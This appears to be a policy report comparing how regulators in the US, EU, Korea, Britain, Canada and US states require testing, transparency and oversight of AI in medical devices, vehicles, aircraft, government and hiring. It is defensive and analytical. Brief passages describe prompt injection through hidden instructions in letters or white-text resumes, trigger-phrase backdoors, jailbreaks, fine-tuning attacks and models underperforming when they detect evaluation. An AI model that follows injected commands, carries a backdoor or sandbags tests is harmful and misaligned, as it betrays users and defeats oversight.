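The FDA recommends a model card for the summary it publishes after authorising a device, but states that the card is "not required". The draft includes an example card and a sample summary with the card filled in. With or without a card, the FDA wants the public summary to state that the device uses AI and to describe the type of model, its limits, the data behind it, the uncertainty of its predictions and any plans for updates. The list does not include attack test results.

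The draft appears never to have become final. The FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026*, which covered the year that ended in September 2026, put the final version on the "B-list", its second tier of priorities, and Jung and Son still treated it as a draft in July. McCarty (2025), in *Device makers wary of FDA guidance for AI-enabled software functions*, reported that two major device makers' trade associations considered the draft at least partly redundant with existing FDA guidance. That may be fair for much of the document, but the FDA's general cybersecurity guidance is no substitute for the draft's list of attacks on models.

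### The 2026 paper on generative AI

In August 2026 the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper on devices that produce text, images or other content. It has less legal weight than a draft. The FDA states that the paper proposes no policy and does not address whether its ideas fit within the agency's existing powers. The comment period closed on 19 October.

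The FDA is considering two scales for judging risk: how far a function goes, from giving general information to acting alone, and how much harm a wrong answer could do. Advice on treating poison ivy would rank low, and advice on whether chest pain needs emergency care would rank high. According to the law firm Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), adding "talk to your doctor" might not lower a function's rank on the first scale.

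The tests would resemble a medical licensing exam, followed by a check in real or realistic clinical conditions. The consultancy Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) lists the ten abilities the exam might cover. One of them, "scope maintenance and boundary adherence", amounts to an adversarial-robustness test. Testers would try hostile prompts, hidden instructions, emotional manipulation and long conversations that drift away from the device's purpose. A device would also fail if it refused too many legitimate requests.

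A separate item, called robustness, covers repeated runs, rephrased questions and information given in a different order. These variations occur without an attacker, so the FDA's paper separates accidents from attacks much as Article 15 of the EU's AI Act does. Testers would examine the finished device as the company intends to sell it, since the device's instructions and filters may make it safer or weaker than the general-purpose model inside. The company would set its pass marks in advance, and the experts grading the answers would have to be independent of both the company and the model's developer.

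A company that builds a medical device on another developer's model may know little about how that developer trained it. To address this, the FDA proposes letting the developer voluntarily send the agency a confidential file, such as a model card, which device makers could refer to in their own applications with permission. The file could cover where the training data came from, known failures, performance by patient group and promises to give notice of updates. FDA reviewers would see the file, but the hospital and the device maker might not. The FDA recognises that developers have limited incentive to disclose this information.

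The most disputed idea is that the FDA might accept more uncertainty before sale in exchange for closer monitoring afterward. An Innolitics article strongly supports this, arguing that a study before launch tests one version of a model in one group of patients, while monitoring continues as both change. Innolitics sells regulatory and engineering services to companies building these devices, so it has an interest in the outcome. Lenz (2026) is more doubtful in *Regulating a Moving Target*, writing that the FDA has suggested similar trades before but has been reluctant to make them, and that the monitoring might need new legal powers.

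The case for replacing some testing before sale with monitoring afterward is good for ordinary errors and drift but much weaker for attacks. One monitoring method under discussion has clinicians review a sample of real outputs, which is a poor way to find rare events. If an attacker alters one conversation in 100,000, reviewers who read 1,000 have about a 1 percent chance of seeing the altered one, so attack tests before sale would still be necessary.

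Observers disagree about whether the FDA has authorised a generative AI device. The Congressional Research Service found none as of June 2026, and MedTech Dive reported in September that no device on the market used the technology in a regulated way. Innolitics points to UpDoc, which the FDA cleared in December 2025. UpDoc holds a conversation with the patient but follows a fixed medical protocol. The answer depends on whether a chat interface is enough to make a device "generative".

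Binding rules are probably far off. According to the law firm Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019, and the key guidance followed years later. In the meantime, companies learned what the agency wanted by looking at which devices it cleared.

### The same threats in Korea and the EU

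Jung and Son found that regulators in all three jurisdictions aim to protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of a device's data and functions. They differ in how specifically they address AI and in what a maker has to report after an attack.

| | United States | Korea | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance on attacks against AI | Seven risks, listed in a draft | A general instruction to add "AI security" requirements and identify threats unique to generative AI | A general call for robust cybersecurity in high-risk AI devices |
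| When a maker must report an attack on a device | When it falls under the general rules on harm to patients | When it affects the device's safety, efficacy or performance | When it causes or could cause serious harm |

Korea published a guideline for generative AI devices in January 2025, nineteen months before the FDA's discussion paper. Most of the hazards Jung and Son quote from it are accidental, such as invented facts, poor data and users who trust the device too much. Korea's general security guideline has a checklist, but applicants must decide which requirements matter for AI. The EU's device regulations require protection against unauthorised access but have no dedicated chapter on cybersecurity. From August 2028, the AI Act will add a list of attacks that devices in its high-risk category must be protected against.

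Korea is stricter once a device is in use. Makers must report "electronic intrusion" to the ministry, healthcare providers and users. The law defines this as acts that affect a device's performance through methods such as hacking, viruses and denial-of-service attacks. It is unclear whether the definition includes a doctored scan that a clinic submits through the normal channel, since that involves no break-in.

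Jung and Son identify a weakness common to all three systems. Device makers manage risk under ISO 14971, an international standard built around injury to patients, so a threat that is unlikely to injure anyone can get low priority even if it is serious in other ways. For example, an outsider who works out that a particular person's record was in a model's training data has harmed that person's privacy but not their health. Because Jung and Son compared documents, they can't tell how often reviewers catch such threats anyway.

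### What the public can see

US makers leave trade secrets and confidential commercial information out of the public summaries of the files that regulators review, and in Europe most of the file stays with the maker and its assessor. A file may include results by race even if its public summary does not. Studies of public records therefore measure what a hospital or patient can find out, but are weak evidence of what the company tested.

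The FDA's public records on AI-enabled medical devices are often incomplete. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) covers the public documents for 691 devices that the agency cleared between September 1995 and July 2023. The documents reported potential health risks, such as false results or user error, for only 6.1 percent of the devices. Almost half of the summaries did not state the study design, and 91.3 percent reported no assessment of bias. Six devices had data from randomised trials.

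Makers recalled 5.8 percent of the devices, 113 times in all. This is not a failure rate for AI, because many of the products are large machines with some AI inside, and the reasons for recall include a cracked probe handle, low battery life and grease that left marks on head scans. Other reasons were closer to the software's medical task, such as flipped images that could lead to a wrong diagnosis.

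Lin and colleagues give an example of the recall details for each of the 40 recalled devices, and none of the examples describes a deliberate attack. This is only slightly reassuring, because the records are a poor source of evidence about attacks. US makers have no specific duty to report security incidents, and Jung and Son note that the adverse-event codes use categories as coarse as "computer software problem". If someone had fooled a model with a doctored image, the database might show only a wrong result, or nothing.

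In 2021 the FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts published ten principles of good machine-learning practice, including the use of representative data and monitoring after sale. Lin and colleagues compared devices cleared before 2021 with those cleared in 2021 or later.

| Share of devices | Before 2021 | 2021 to July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing or validation data available online | 1.6% | 28.4% |
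| Assessment of demographic bias reported | 2.5% | 19.3% |
| Results of a safety assessment reported | 36.8% | 13.4% |
| Linked to a peer-reviewed publication | 43.7% | 31.9% |

Reporting improved on the subjects the principles had made prominent and got worse on safety assessments. The comparison has no control group, so it can't show that the principles caused either change. The drop in publications may be partly because researchers have had longer to write about older devices.

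*Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) examined the summaries of all 168 AI devices that the FDA authorised in 2024. Sex appeared in 43.5 percent of the summaries and race or ethnicity in 15.5 percent, up from 3.6 percent for race or ethnicity in an earlier study of devices from 1995 to 2023. Only 29.2 percent gave both sensitivity (the share of sick people a device classifies correctly) and specificity (the share of healthy people it classifies correctly). Readers need both because a device that classifies everyone as sick has perfect sensitivity but zero specificity.

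Cybersecurity came up in 54.2 percent of the summaries, but a mention could be a single sentence about encryption. Almarie and colleagues also traced the older devices that companies compared their products with under the 510(k) route. Of 141 such devices, 50 were not on the FDA's list of AI products. Showing that a new device is equivalent to one with no learned model provides no evidence about whether it resists adversarial examples, so that evidence has to come from the new device's own tests.

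European buyers could find little more information. In *A trustworthy AI reality-check*, Fehr, Citro and colleagues (2024) scored 14 radiology products on sale in Europe in January 2023, all in a medium-to-high risk class. They searched company websites, open-access papers and the EU's device database for answers to 55 questions, giving a full point for a complete answer and half a point for a partial one. The products scored between 6.4 and 60.9 percent, with a median of 29.1 percent.

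Companies usually explained what a product was for. Ten of the 14 published some performance results, but only one gave any information on potential harm from wrong predictions, and none explained how it monitored for bias. The EU database listed just four of the products and contained nothing on how their makers had designed or tested them.

These scores are somewhat rough because one researcher assigned them, spent at most ten minutes on each company's website, and counted every question equally. A missing certificate could therefore lower a score as much as missing test results. Products without open-access papers scored lowest, which partly reflects the method. But a hospital buyer with an afternoon to compare products would probably not have found much more.

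### Vehicles

UN Regulation No. 155, on vehicle cybersecurity, has applied in the EU to new vehicle types since July 2022 and to all new vehicles since July 2024. The manufacturer first needs a certificate, valid for up to three years, showing that it manages cyber risks properly across the company. It then needs approval for each vehicle type. To get it, the manufacturer must assess the risks, protect the vehicle and test whether the protections work. The approval authority or its technical service also checks a sample of the protections on a real vehicle. The AI Act requires less outside scrutiny for software that ranks job applicants.

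An annex lists threats that manufacturers must consider, including fake satellite-positioning messages, corrupted updates and interference with sensors. It does not mention machine learning, poisoned training data or adversarial examples. An authority could use the entry on sensors to ask about attacks on perception, the part of the system that interprets camera and radar data. But a manufacturer could argue that a sticker that makes the model misread a speed-limit sign does not interfere with the sensor, because the camera still records the sign and sticker accurately. Researchers have staged attacks of this kind on road-sign recognition.

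UN Regulation No. 157 covers automated lane keeping, in which the car steers and brakes itself on motorways. It requires that cyberattacks not impair the system, but accepts compliance with Regulation No. 155 as proof, so any gap in No. 155 also affects No. 157. The UN's vehicle forum had scheduled a vote for June 2026 on a broader regulation for automated driving systems. The draft centres on a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe enough. A manufacturer could include tests with doctored road signs in its safety case, and an authority could ask for them.

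### Aircraft

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) requires makers of large aeroplanes to protect onboard systems against "intentional unauthorised electronic interactions". Under EASA's guidance, these include malware and forged data but not physical attacks. False markings painted beside a runway to mislead a camera-based landing system would be hard to fit into that definition.

EASA's AI proposals come closer to covering them. Under the objectives in its 2024 concept paper, companies seeking approval for machine learning in aviation should identify any resulting security risks that could affect safety, including risks to the datasets, and verify that their defences work. In November 2025 EASA published its first formal proposal on trustworthy AI, which covers systems that assist people or work alongside them, and took comments until February 2026. It planned a second proposal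 to apply the framework to particular areas of aviation. Until EASA adopts final rules, the company behind that landing system would have to agree with the agency, project by project, on whether to test it against painted markings.

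## What must employers and public agencies do, and do they do it?

A US federal agency doesn't need outside approval to use an AI system to flag suspicious loans, and a private employer doesn't need a permit to rank job applicants with one. In most cases the agency or employer decides for itself whether a rule applies, carries out the required steps and reports on them. Its compliance record therefore depends heavily on which systems it decided the rules cover.

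### The federal minimum practices

The April 2025 memo from OMB, known as M-25-21, gave agencies one year to apply seven minimum practices to high-impact AI. By 3 April 2026 each agency had to:

1. Test the system before deployment.
2. Complete an impact assessment covering the system's purpose, data, costs and possible effects on privacy and civil rights, with a review by someone in the agency who did not help develop it.
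3. Monitor the system in use for problems with performance, security and people's rights.
4. Train the staff who operate it.
5. Provide suitable human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe.
6. Give people affected by its decisions a human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate.
7. Let users and the public submit feedback.

An agency must safely stop using a high-impact system that does not meet these conditions. The rules cover old and new systems, whether the agency bought or built them. They exempt national security systems and the intelligence agencies.

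Most of this comes from the 2024 memo that M-25-21 replaced. The Trump administration kept the core practices, the chief AI officers who oversee them, and the annual public inventory of each agency's AI uses. Quinn Anex-Ries of the advocacy group Center for Democracy & Technology told IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that the new single category should be easier to apply because agencies make only one determination.

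Most of the protections that disappeared were ones the public would have noticed. In 2024 OMB required agencies to tell people when AI had led to a decision against them, such as a denied benefit, and to let them opt out in favour of a human where practicable. Agencies also had to check whether a rights-impacting system worked significantly worse for some demographic groups, and to stop using it for decisions if they could not adequately reduce the risk of unlawful discrimination. M-25-21 imposes none of these duties, although the impact assessment must still describe any planned measures against unlawful discrimination. The right to appeal is less useful without the notice, since people rarely appeal against a system they don't know about.

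OMB's 2024 memo named model cards as one way to get adequate documentation from a vendor. In 2025 OMB still encouraged agencies to document a purchased system's capabilities, limits and training data, but no longer mentioned model cards.

An agency has two lawful ways to keep using a system without completing every practice. A pilot is exempt if it is small and short, the chief AI officer certifies it, and the agency applies the practices where practicable. The chief AI officer can also waive a practice that would increase risk overall or seriously impede critical operations. The officer can't delegate that decision and must renew it every year and report it to OMB within 30 days. The agency must publish a summary of each waiver with its justification.

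### Does "pre-deployment testing" cover attacks?

The testing clause in M-25-21 requires testing that reflects "expected real-world outcomes" but does not mention attacks, though elsewhere in the memo OMB lists adversarial evasion among the sources of AI risk, as it did in 2024. An agency that cannot see a vendor's code, model or data must test in some other way, such as sending queries and studying the answers.

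The memo allows adversarial testing, and arguably implies it for some systems, but does not require it. An agency could reasonably conclude that a fraud detector needs an adversarial-robustness test, because fraudsters will predictably adapt to the detector. The vendor's secrecy would not excuse skipping the test, since the agency could still try black-box attacks. But an agency that only measured accuracy on last year's claims could also truthfully say it had tested the detector before deployment.

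Readers of the public inventories can't tell which kind of test an agency ran. Under OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), agencies answer nine questions about risk for each deployed high-impact use. Seven are multiple choice, including the one on whether the agency tested the system before deployment. One is a checklist, and only the one about potential impacts takes a written answer. No question covers the test's method, its result or what the agency changed afterwards.

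Australia's government standard is more explicit. Under *Statement 28* of the Digital Transformation Agency (DTA), agencies "must" test a system's speed and use of resources under load, its safety measures against bad inputs and deliberate faults, and its reliability over long periods and in extreme conditions. They "should" also do adversarial testing, which the DTA describes as red-teaming that tries to break security and privacy measures. The attacks it lists include poisoned datasets, backdoors (hidden triggers planted in a model), evasion and reverse engineering.

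The compulsory tests overlap a little with the optional one, because they include "incorrect or harmful inputs". A tester could meet that criterion by typing nonsense or abuse into a benefits chatbot and seeing it decline politely. In the optional test, a red-teamer would keep rewording a refused request until the chatbot complied or time ran out. Australian officials can see from the text that these are different tests and which one they may skip, while American officials have to work that out for themselves.

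### What agencies did by the deadline

The federal record was poor before the April 2026 deadline for putting the required practices in place. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) analysed the 2025 inventories, in which 41 agencies reported more than 3,600 AI uses. The agencies classed 445 of them as high-impact, and more than 85 percent of the deployed high-impact uses lacked some of the required risk information. Some of this information may have been missing because agencies were still working on it, as they began publishing the inventories in January 2026, before the practices were due.

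After the deadline passed, FedScoop contacted 28 agencies for *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* and compared their answers with their inventories. The responses ranged from complete paperwork to no reply.

| What the agency did | Example | Effect on the system in use |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the form | The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) filled in all nine fields for 90 deployed uses, including tools that help review colonoscopies and breast exams | Unknown, because the form does not record what testing found or changed |
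| Completed part of it | NASA said its one high-impact use had proper guardrails, but its inventory showed no finished independent review | Probably none so far |
| Reclassified the use | The Department of Energy relabelled two Microsoft Copilot uses at Oak Ridge National Laboratory as not high-impact | Probably none, and the minimum practices no longer apply |
| Withdrew the use | VA retired four high-impact uses or moved them back to pre-deployment | The system should no longer affect anyone |
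| Published no update | Transportation, Commerce, Justice, Health and Human Services, and Homeland Security | Unknown |

VA's four withdrawals are the best evidence in the survey that the deadline changed which AI uses an agency ran. VA withdrew about 4 percent of the 94 uses involved, and it may have had other reasons for some of the withdrawals. The Department of Labor said it had paused or discontinued every use that fell short. That would be stronger evidence, but the department's new inventory listed only one high-impact use, a tool that removes personal information from documents.

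FedScoop found hardly any waivers. The Department of Energy had one, which excused a document-search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory from independent review, even though the department did not class the tool as high-impact and so needed no waiver. The scarcity of waivers might mean that agencies found the practices manageable, or that they had easier ways to avoid them. An agency that reclassifies a system escapes all seven practices and doesn't have to renew the decision every year.

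Homeland Security published its update in July, more than three months late. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) reports that the department, which has more than 50 high-impact uses, had mostly filled in the risk fields but had removed information from some entries. Customs and Border Protection reclassified a mobile identity tool for travellers as not high-impact without giving a reason, and erased its published answers about safeguards. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) relabelled a licence-plate reader as a pilot, although the department had said the tool went into operation in September 2025. ICE also deleted the tool's safeguard answers, which had all read "in-progress".

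ICE also retired two high-impact tools. One was the "Hurricane Score", which since 2019 had rated, on a scale of one to five, how likely a person was to abscond while their immigration case was pending. The other screened job applicants' resumes and had been in use only since January. Both retirements count as real changes in behaviour, because the tools can no longer make errors about people. But the inventory gives no reasons for them, so the minimum practices may not have played any part. Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings guessed that the Hurricane Score hadn't helped ICE as intended.

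According to the same July update, ICE had been using a translation tool for immigration interviews since June 2025, although it had previously listed the tool as not yet deployed.

### Systems outside the count

Agencies have applied the rules least where they had the most discretion, in deciding which AI uses are high-impact. The test, as in 2024, is whether the AI's output is a "principal basis" for a decision or action with significant effects. An official can exempt a use in any of the 15 categories presumed high-impact under the memo by recording the decision in writing. According to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, agencies did so for 110 uses in the 2025 inventories.

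Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the 2024 and 2025 inventories by agency and name. Of those that agencies had flagged as rights- or safety-impacting in 2024, 175 kept an equivalent label and 32 lost it, including nine law-enforcement uses at the Department of Justice. Another eight uses gained a label. For more than half of the uses that lost theirs, agencies said the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. Most sensitive uses in the matched group therefore stayed within the rules, but the group leaves out uses that agencies renamed or never listed.

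Inspectors general, the watchdogs inside federal agencies, have since found some of the tools missing from agencies' lists. In June 2026, VA OIG's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026) examined two general-purpose chatbots, VA GPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat. Clinicians were using them to help document patients' care, but VA had not classified either as high-impact, which would have required testing before deployment and human oversight, as Nextgov's *VA’s AI chatbots not designated high-impact, despite clinical use, watchdog says* (2026) reports. Both were therefore missing from VA's list of 90 uses, for which it had a complete set of forms.

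The Small Business Administration had reported no high-impact AI uses. Its inspector general found in September that it had no process for identifying them, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026). The agency's inventory omitted a pilot program to detect fraud in pandemic loans, which managers told the inspectors was not high-impact. The inspector general disagreed, with good reason, since OMB's list of uses presumed to be high-impact includes detecting fraudulent use of government services. The agency accepted all six of the inspector general's recommendations.

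Government guidance has also narrowed the high-impact category. In August the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal hiring, advised agencies that AI used to evaluate job applicants is generally not high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). OMB's list of uses presumed to be high-impact includes hiring and pre-employment screening, and the EU classifies software that filters applicants as high-risk. OPM reasons that if an official independently reviews the data and evaluates the logic before adopting the AI's work, the official's review justifies the decision. OPM's chief information officer, Adam Starr, said that "overly cautious" agencies had been treating every use of AI in hiring as high-impact.

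OPM's reasoning is stronger for applicants an official reviews than for the rest. Suppose a tool reads 400 applications and recommends 20. An official who studies those 20 carefully has independent grounds for the final choice. Nobody has reviewed the other 380, so the tool's output almost entirely decided their outcome. An official would still review a weak applicant who got into the top 20 by using the right keywords, but not a strong applicant whom the tool misread and left out.

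Friedler, who contributed to the 2024 memo, told FedScoop that it can be very hard to tell whether AI is a principal basis for a decision, and much easier to tell whether it is part of the process. Her standard would close most of these gaps, but it would also cover many trivial uses, such as a search tool that an official consults once. Agencies with few technical staff would have to spread their testing across all of them. A fair compromise might be to keep the present standard but treat any tool that ranks or filters people as a principal basis for what happens to those it filters out.

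The accuracy of the inventories also depends on the agencies' own reporting. The GAO, Congress's audit office, had earlier recommended that 15 agencies correct their inventories. In a separate review, it told Homeland Security to start checking that its submissions were accurate.

### Public registers in Britain and Canada

The British and Canadian governments rely more on publication, and both have had trouble getting departments to publish. The UK made its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard mandatory for central government departments in February 2024. It covers tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public or that deal directly with the public. Each record explains what a tool does, what data it uses, how people oversee it and what its risks are. In January 2025, Parliament's Public Accounts Committee counted only 33 published records.

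Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires departments to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before they launch a system that makes or supports decisions about people. Officials answer a questionnaire, and the score determines how much peer review and human involvement the system needs. Departments are supposed to publish the results. In April 2024 the government's website listed only 18 assessments, while researchers at Western University in Ontario had compiled a register of about 300 government AI tools.

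Many of the 300 tools make no decisions about individuals and fall outside the directive, so 18 out of 300 isn't a compliance rate. The British figure has the same weakness, because no one outside government knows how many tools should have had a record. The US inventories are better in this respect because they list uses that agencies presumed to be high-impact and then exempted. Critics can therefore dispute particular exemptions, as they have with Homeland Security's.

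### New York City's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, is the best-studied rule for private employers. An employer that uses an "automated employment decision tool" to screen candidates for jobs or promotion must have had an independent auditor check it for bias within the previous year. The employer must also post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation, and each day of unlawful use is a separate violation.

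The audit consists of calculating an impact ratio for each group of candidates, by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. The ratio is the share of the group that the tool selects, divided by the share for the most-selected group. If a tool advances 50 percent of men and 30 percent of women, the impact ratio for women is 0.6. US regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.6 and keep using the tool, although it may then have to defend itself under ordinary discrimination law.

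The calculation does not cover age or disability, or whether the tool picks people who turn out to be good at the job. The auditor can sometimes pool data from several employers, and the published ratio may then reveal little about the employer that posts it. The audit also does not test for manipulation, although FedScoop notes that candidates already rework their resumes to suit screening tools. An adversarial-robustness test would measure how far a few added keywords, or instructions in white text on a white page, could move a candidate up the list.

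The law's largest loophole is that it covers a tool only if the tool substantially assists or replaces a person's discretion. Under the city's rules, this means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions. An employer whose recruiters look at each score alongside a resume can decide that its tool is exempt. This is much like the "principal basis" test for federal agencies, except that the employer doesn't have to record its reasoning or report it to anyone.

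In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for the required documents, as a job applicant might. They found audit reports from 18 employers (about 5 percent) and notices to candidates from 13 (about 3 percent). The researchers do not conclude that the other employers broke the law, since some may have used no such tool or judged theirs exempt. They use the term "null compliance" for cases where an outsider finds no documents on a website and cannot tell whether the employer is breaking the law.

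Employers also have a reason not to publish their audits. A poor impact ratio on a company's website is useful evidence for anyone who wants to sue it, while an employer that posts nothing has little to fear unless the city investigates. The published audits therefore probably show better results than is typical of the tools in use.

The city rarely investigated. The New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, audited enforcement in December 2025 and found that the responsible department, Consumer and Worker Protection, acted mainly on complaints and had received only two in two years. Three-quarters of the auditors' test calls about these tools to the city's helpline never reached the department. The department reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but the state's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. Complaints are a poor trigger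 for investigations because a rejected candidate who received no notice has no way of knowing that software was involved.

### Colorado's replacement law

Colorado's 2024 AI law was much more ambitious, but it never took effect. It would have required companies that use AI for consequential decisions, including hiring, lending and housing, to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination, run a risk-management program and complete regular impact assessments. Legislators postponed its start from February to June 2026, then replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower law that applies from 1 January 2027.

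The new law drops the risk-management programs and impact assessments. Instead, it gives people notice that an automated system is involved, an explanation of decisions that go against them and a route to human review. These are close to the protections that federal agencies lost in 2025. They may help a rejected applicant correct a mistake in the data, but they don't require the employer to look for weaknesses before using the system.

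## What is required of the general-purpose models underneath?

Many chatbots in hospitals and public agencies run on a general-purpose model that another company trained. The firm that builds the chatbot adds its own instructions, filters and documents, but the chatbot inherits the model's weaknesses. If the model tends to follow commands hidden in the text it processes, a tool that summarises referral letters will probably follow commands hidden in those letters, unless the builder finds a way to block them.

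The builder can look for such weaknesses by sending the model hostile prompts and reading the answers. But the builder usually can't inspect the training data for poisoned records, or find out which attacks the developer tried and how often they worked. A model may also contain a backdoor that only one rare phrase triggers, and a builder who doesn't know the phrase is unlikely to try it by chance.

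The EU, three US states and China have placed duties on the companies that develop or offer general-purpose models. Most Western rules on testing are about disasters such as biological attacks, so they do little to help someone building a benefits chatbot.

### What developers owe regulators and builders

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act has applied to new general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. Developers of older models have until August 2027 to comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 53* page, each developer must prepare a file on how it trained and tested the model, including the evaluation results, and give it to regulators on request. The developer must also give firms that plan to build on the model enough information to have "a good understanding of the capabilities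 and limitations" of the model and to comply with the Act themselves.

The two files have very different minimum contents. For builders, Annex XII of the EU AI Act lists items such as the model's intended tasks, its acceptable-use policy, the format and maximum size of inputs, and the type and origin of the training data, but not evaluation results. Annex XI does require a detailed account of evaluation results and any adversarial testing, but only in the regulators' file and only for the most powerful models. A builder could reasonably argue that Article 53 entitles them to know how often attacks on a model succeed, because nobody can understand its limitations otherwise. But a reluctant developer can point out that Annex XII doesn't mention attacks.

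Developers of free and open-source models do not have to provide either file if they publish the model's parameters, architecture and usage information. This exemption does not cover the most powerful models. A hospital that builds on a small open model may therefore get no documentation of how the developer cleaned the training data. But the hospital can download the model and run white-box attacks on it, which a customer of a closed model cannot do.

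### The model documentation form

The Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice in July 2025 to help developers comply. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter* (Oliver and Bommasani, 2025) sets out what signatories must document and provides a form for doing it. Signatories keep each version of the documentation for ten years after the model's release. They are encouraged to consider publishing some of it, but don't have to.

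Each entry on the European Commission's *Model Documentation Form* has tick boxes showing whether it goes to the AI Office (the Commission's unit that supervises these models), to national authorities or to builders. Builders receive the model's intended or prohibited uses, the kinds of system it suits, the hardware and software it needs, and a general description of how the developer cleaned and processed its data.

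Some of the information that goes only to regulators would be useful to a builder:

- The subjects, regions and languages that the training data covers.
- Any methods the developer used to detect unsuitable data sources or to address bias in the data.
- Evidence, such as a cryptographic hash, that a downloaded copy of the model is authentic.

The form has no field for test results, so even a complete form would not show whether anyone had tested the model against attacks. Builders can ask for more information, and a signatory must answer within 14 days, except in exceptional circumstances, if the builder needs the information to understand the model's relevant limits or to comply with the Act. The developer may still withhold trade secrets, and the builder has to know what to ask for.

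### Adversarial testing under Article 55

The EU AI Act requires adversarial testing of models with "systemic risk", meaning risks that come with the most advanced capabilities and could spread widely. It presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. *Article 55* requires developers to evaluate these models with state-of-the-art methods, which includes conducting and documenting adversarial testing. They must also reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 114* page adds that developers should evaluate the model in particular before it first goes on the market, and that their own staff or outsiders may do the adversarial testing.

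*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, requires every signatory with such a model to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; loss of human control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers. Signatories must also consider whether the model creates other systemic risks, such as risks to privacy or non-discrimination.

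Evaluators must test whether the model's safety measures survive jailbreaks and fine-tuning attacks, in which someone retrains the model to remove its refusals. They must be at least as good at drawing out dangerous abilities as the attackers in the risk scenario. They must also reduce the chance that the model underperforms because it detects that it is being tested. Samwald and colleagues consider 20 business days enough for most evaluations.

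Independent outsiders must also evaluate the model, unless it is no riskier than one already assessed or the developer has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. The developer then uses its own criteria to decide whether the risks are acceptable, and may release the model only if they are. It sends the AI Office a report with all the relevant results and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation. It publishes a summary only if one is needed to assess or reduce systemic risk.

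This is much more demanding than the testing rules for high-risk systems. But a model could do well in these evaluations and still be a poor choice for a benefits agency. Its refusal to help make a nerve agent is weak evidence about whether a sentence hidden in a landlord's letter could change its answer on housing benefit.

The incident rules leave a similar gap. Signatories must report an infringement of fundamental-rights obligations to the AI Office within 15 days of learning that their model was involved, and must tell builders how to report incidents. But the chapter does not commit signatories to warning other builders that use the same model.

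### Signatories and enforcement

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page lists 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code restricts innovation, but Euronews (2025) notes that the company must still comply with the Act. Alibaba and DeepSeek, whose open models are widely used, aren't on the list either. A developer that hasn't signed must show the Commission another adequate way of complying, so its customers can't rely on the 14-day limit.

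The Commission gained its enforcement powers over these developers on 2 August 2026. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), it can demand information, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, order the developer to reduce a risk, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Gao (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* that it can also have a model taken off the market.

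The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about Article 55. This shows that the office has begun to check paperwork. Checking the test results independently would take much more work, and the office's evaluation unit had only 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

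The AI Office supervises a chatbot directly if the same company developed both the chatbot and its underlying model. National authorities supervise most others. Member states had until August 2025 to tell the Commission which body would be their point of contact, but Gao reports that only eight had done so by March 2026.

### California, New York and Illinois

Three US states regulate the developers of "frontier" models, which California defines as those trained with more than 10^26 operations. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes the three laws as nearly identical, apart from an audit requirement in Illinois. The heaviest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's dates and reporting deadlines in the table come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

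| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| What developers publish | A safety framework and a report on each new model | A safety framework and a report on each new model | The same, plus an audit summary and a redacted audit report |
| Specific test or pass mark | None | None | None |
| Critical safety incidents | Report within 15 days | Report within 72 hours | Report to the state |
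| Independent audit | None | None | Every year, from 2028 |

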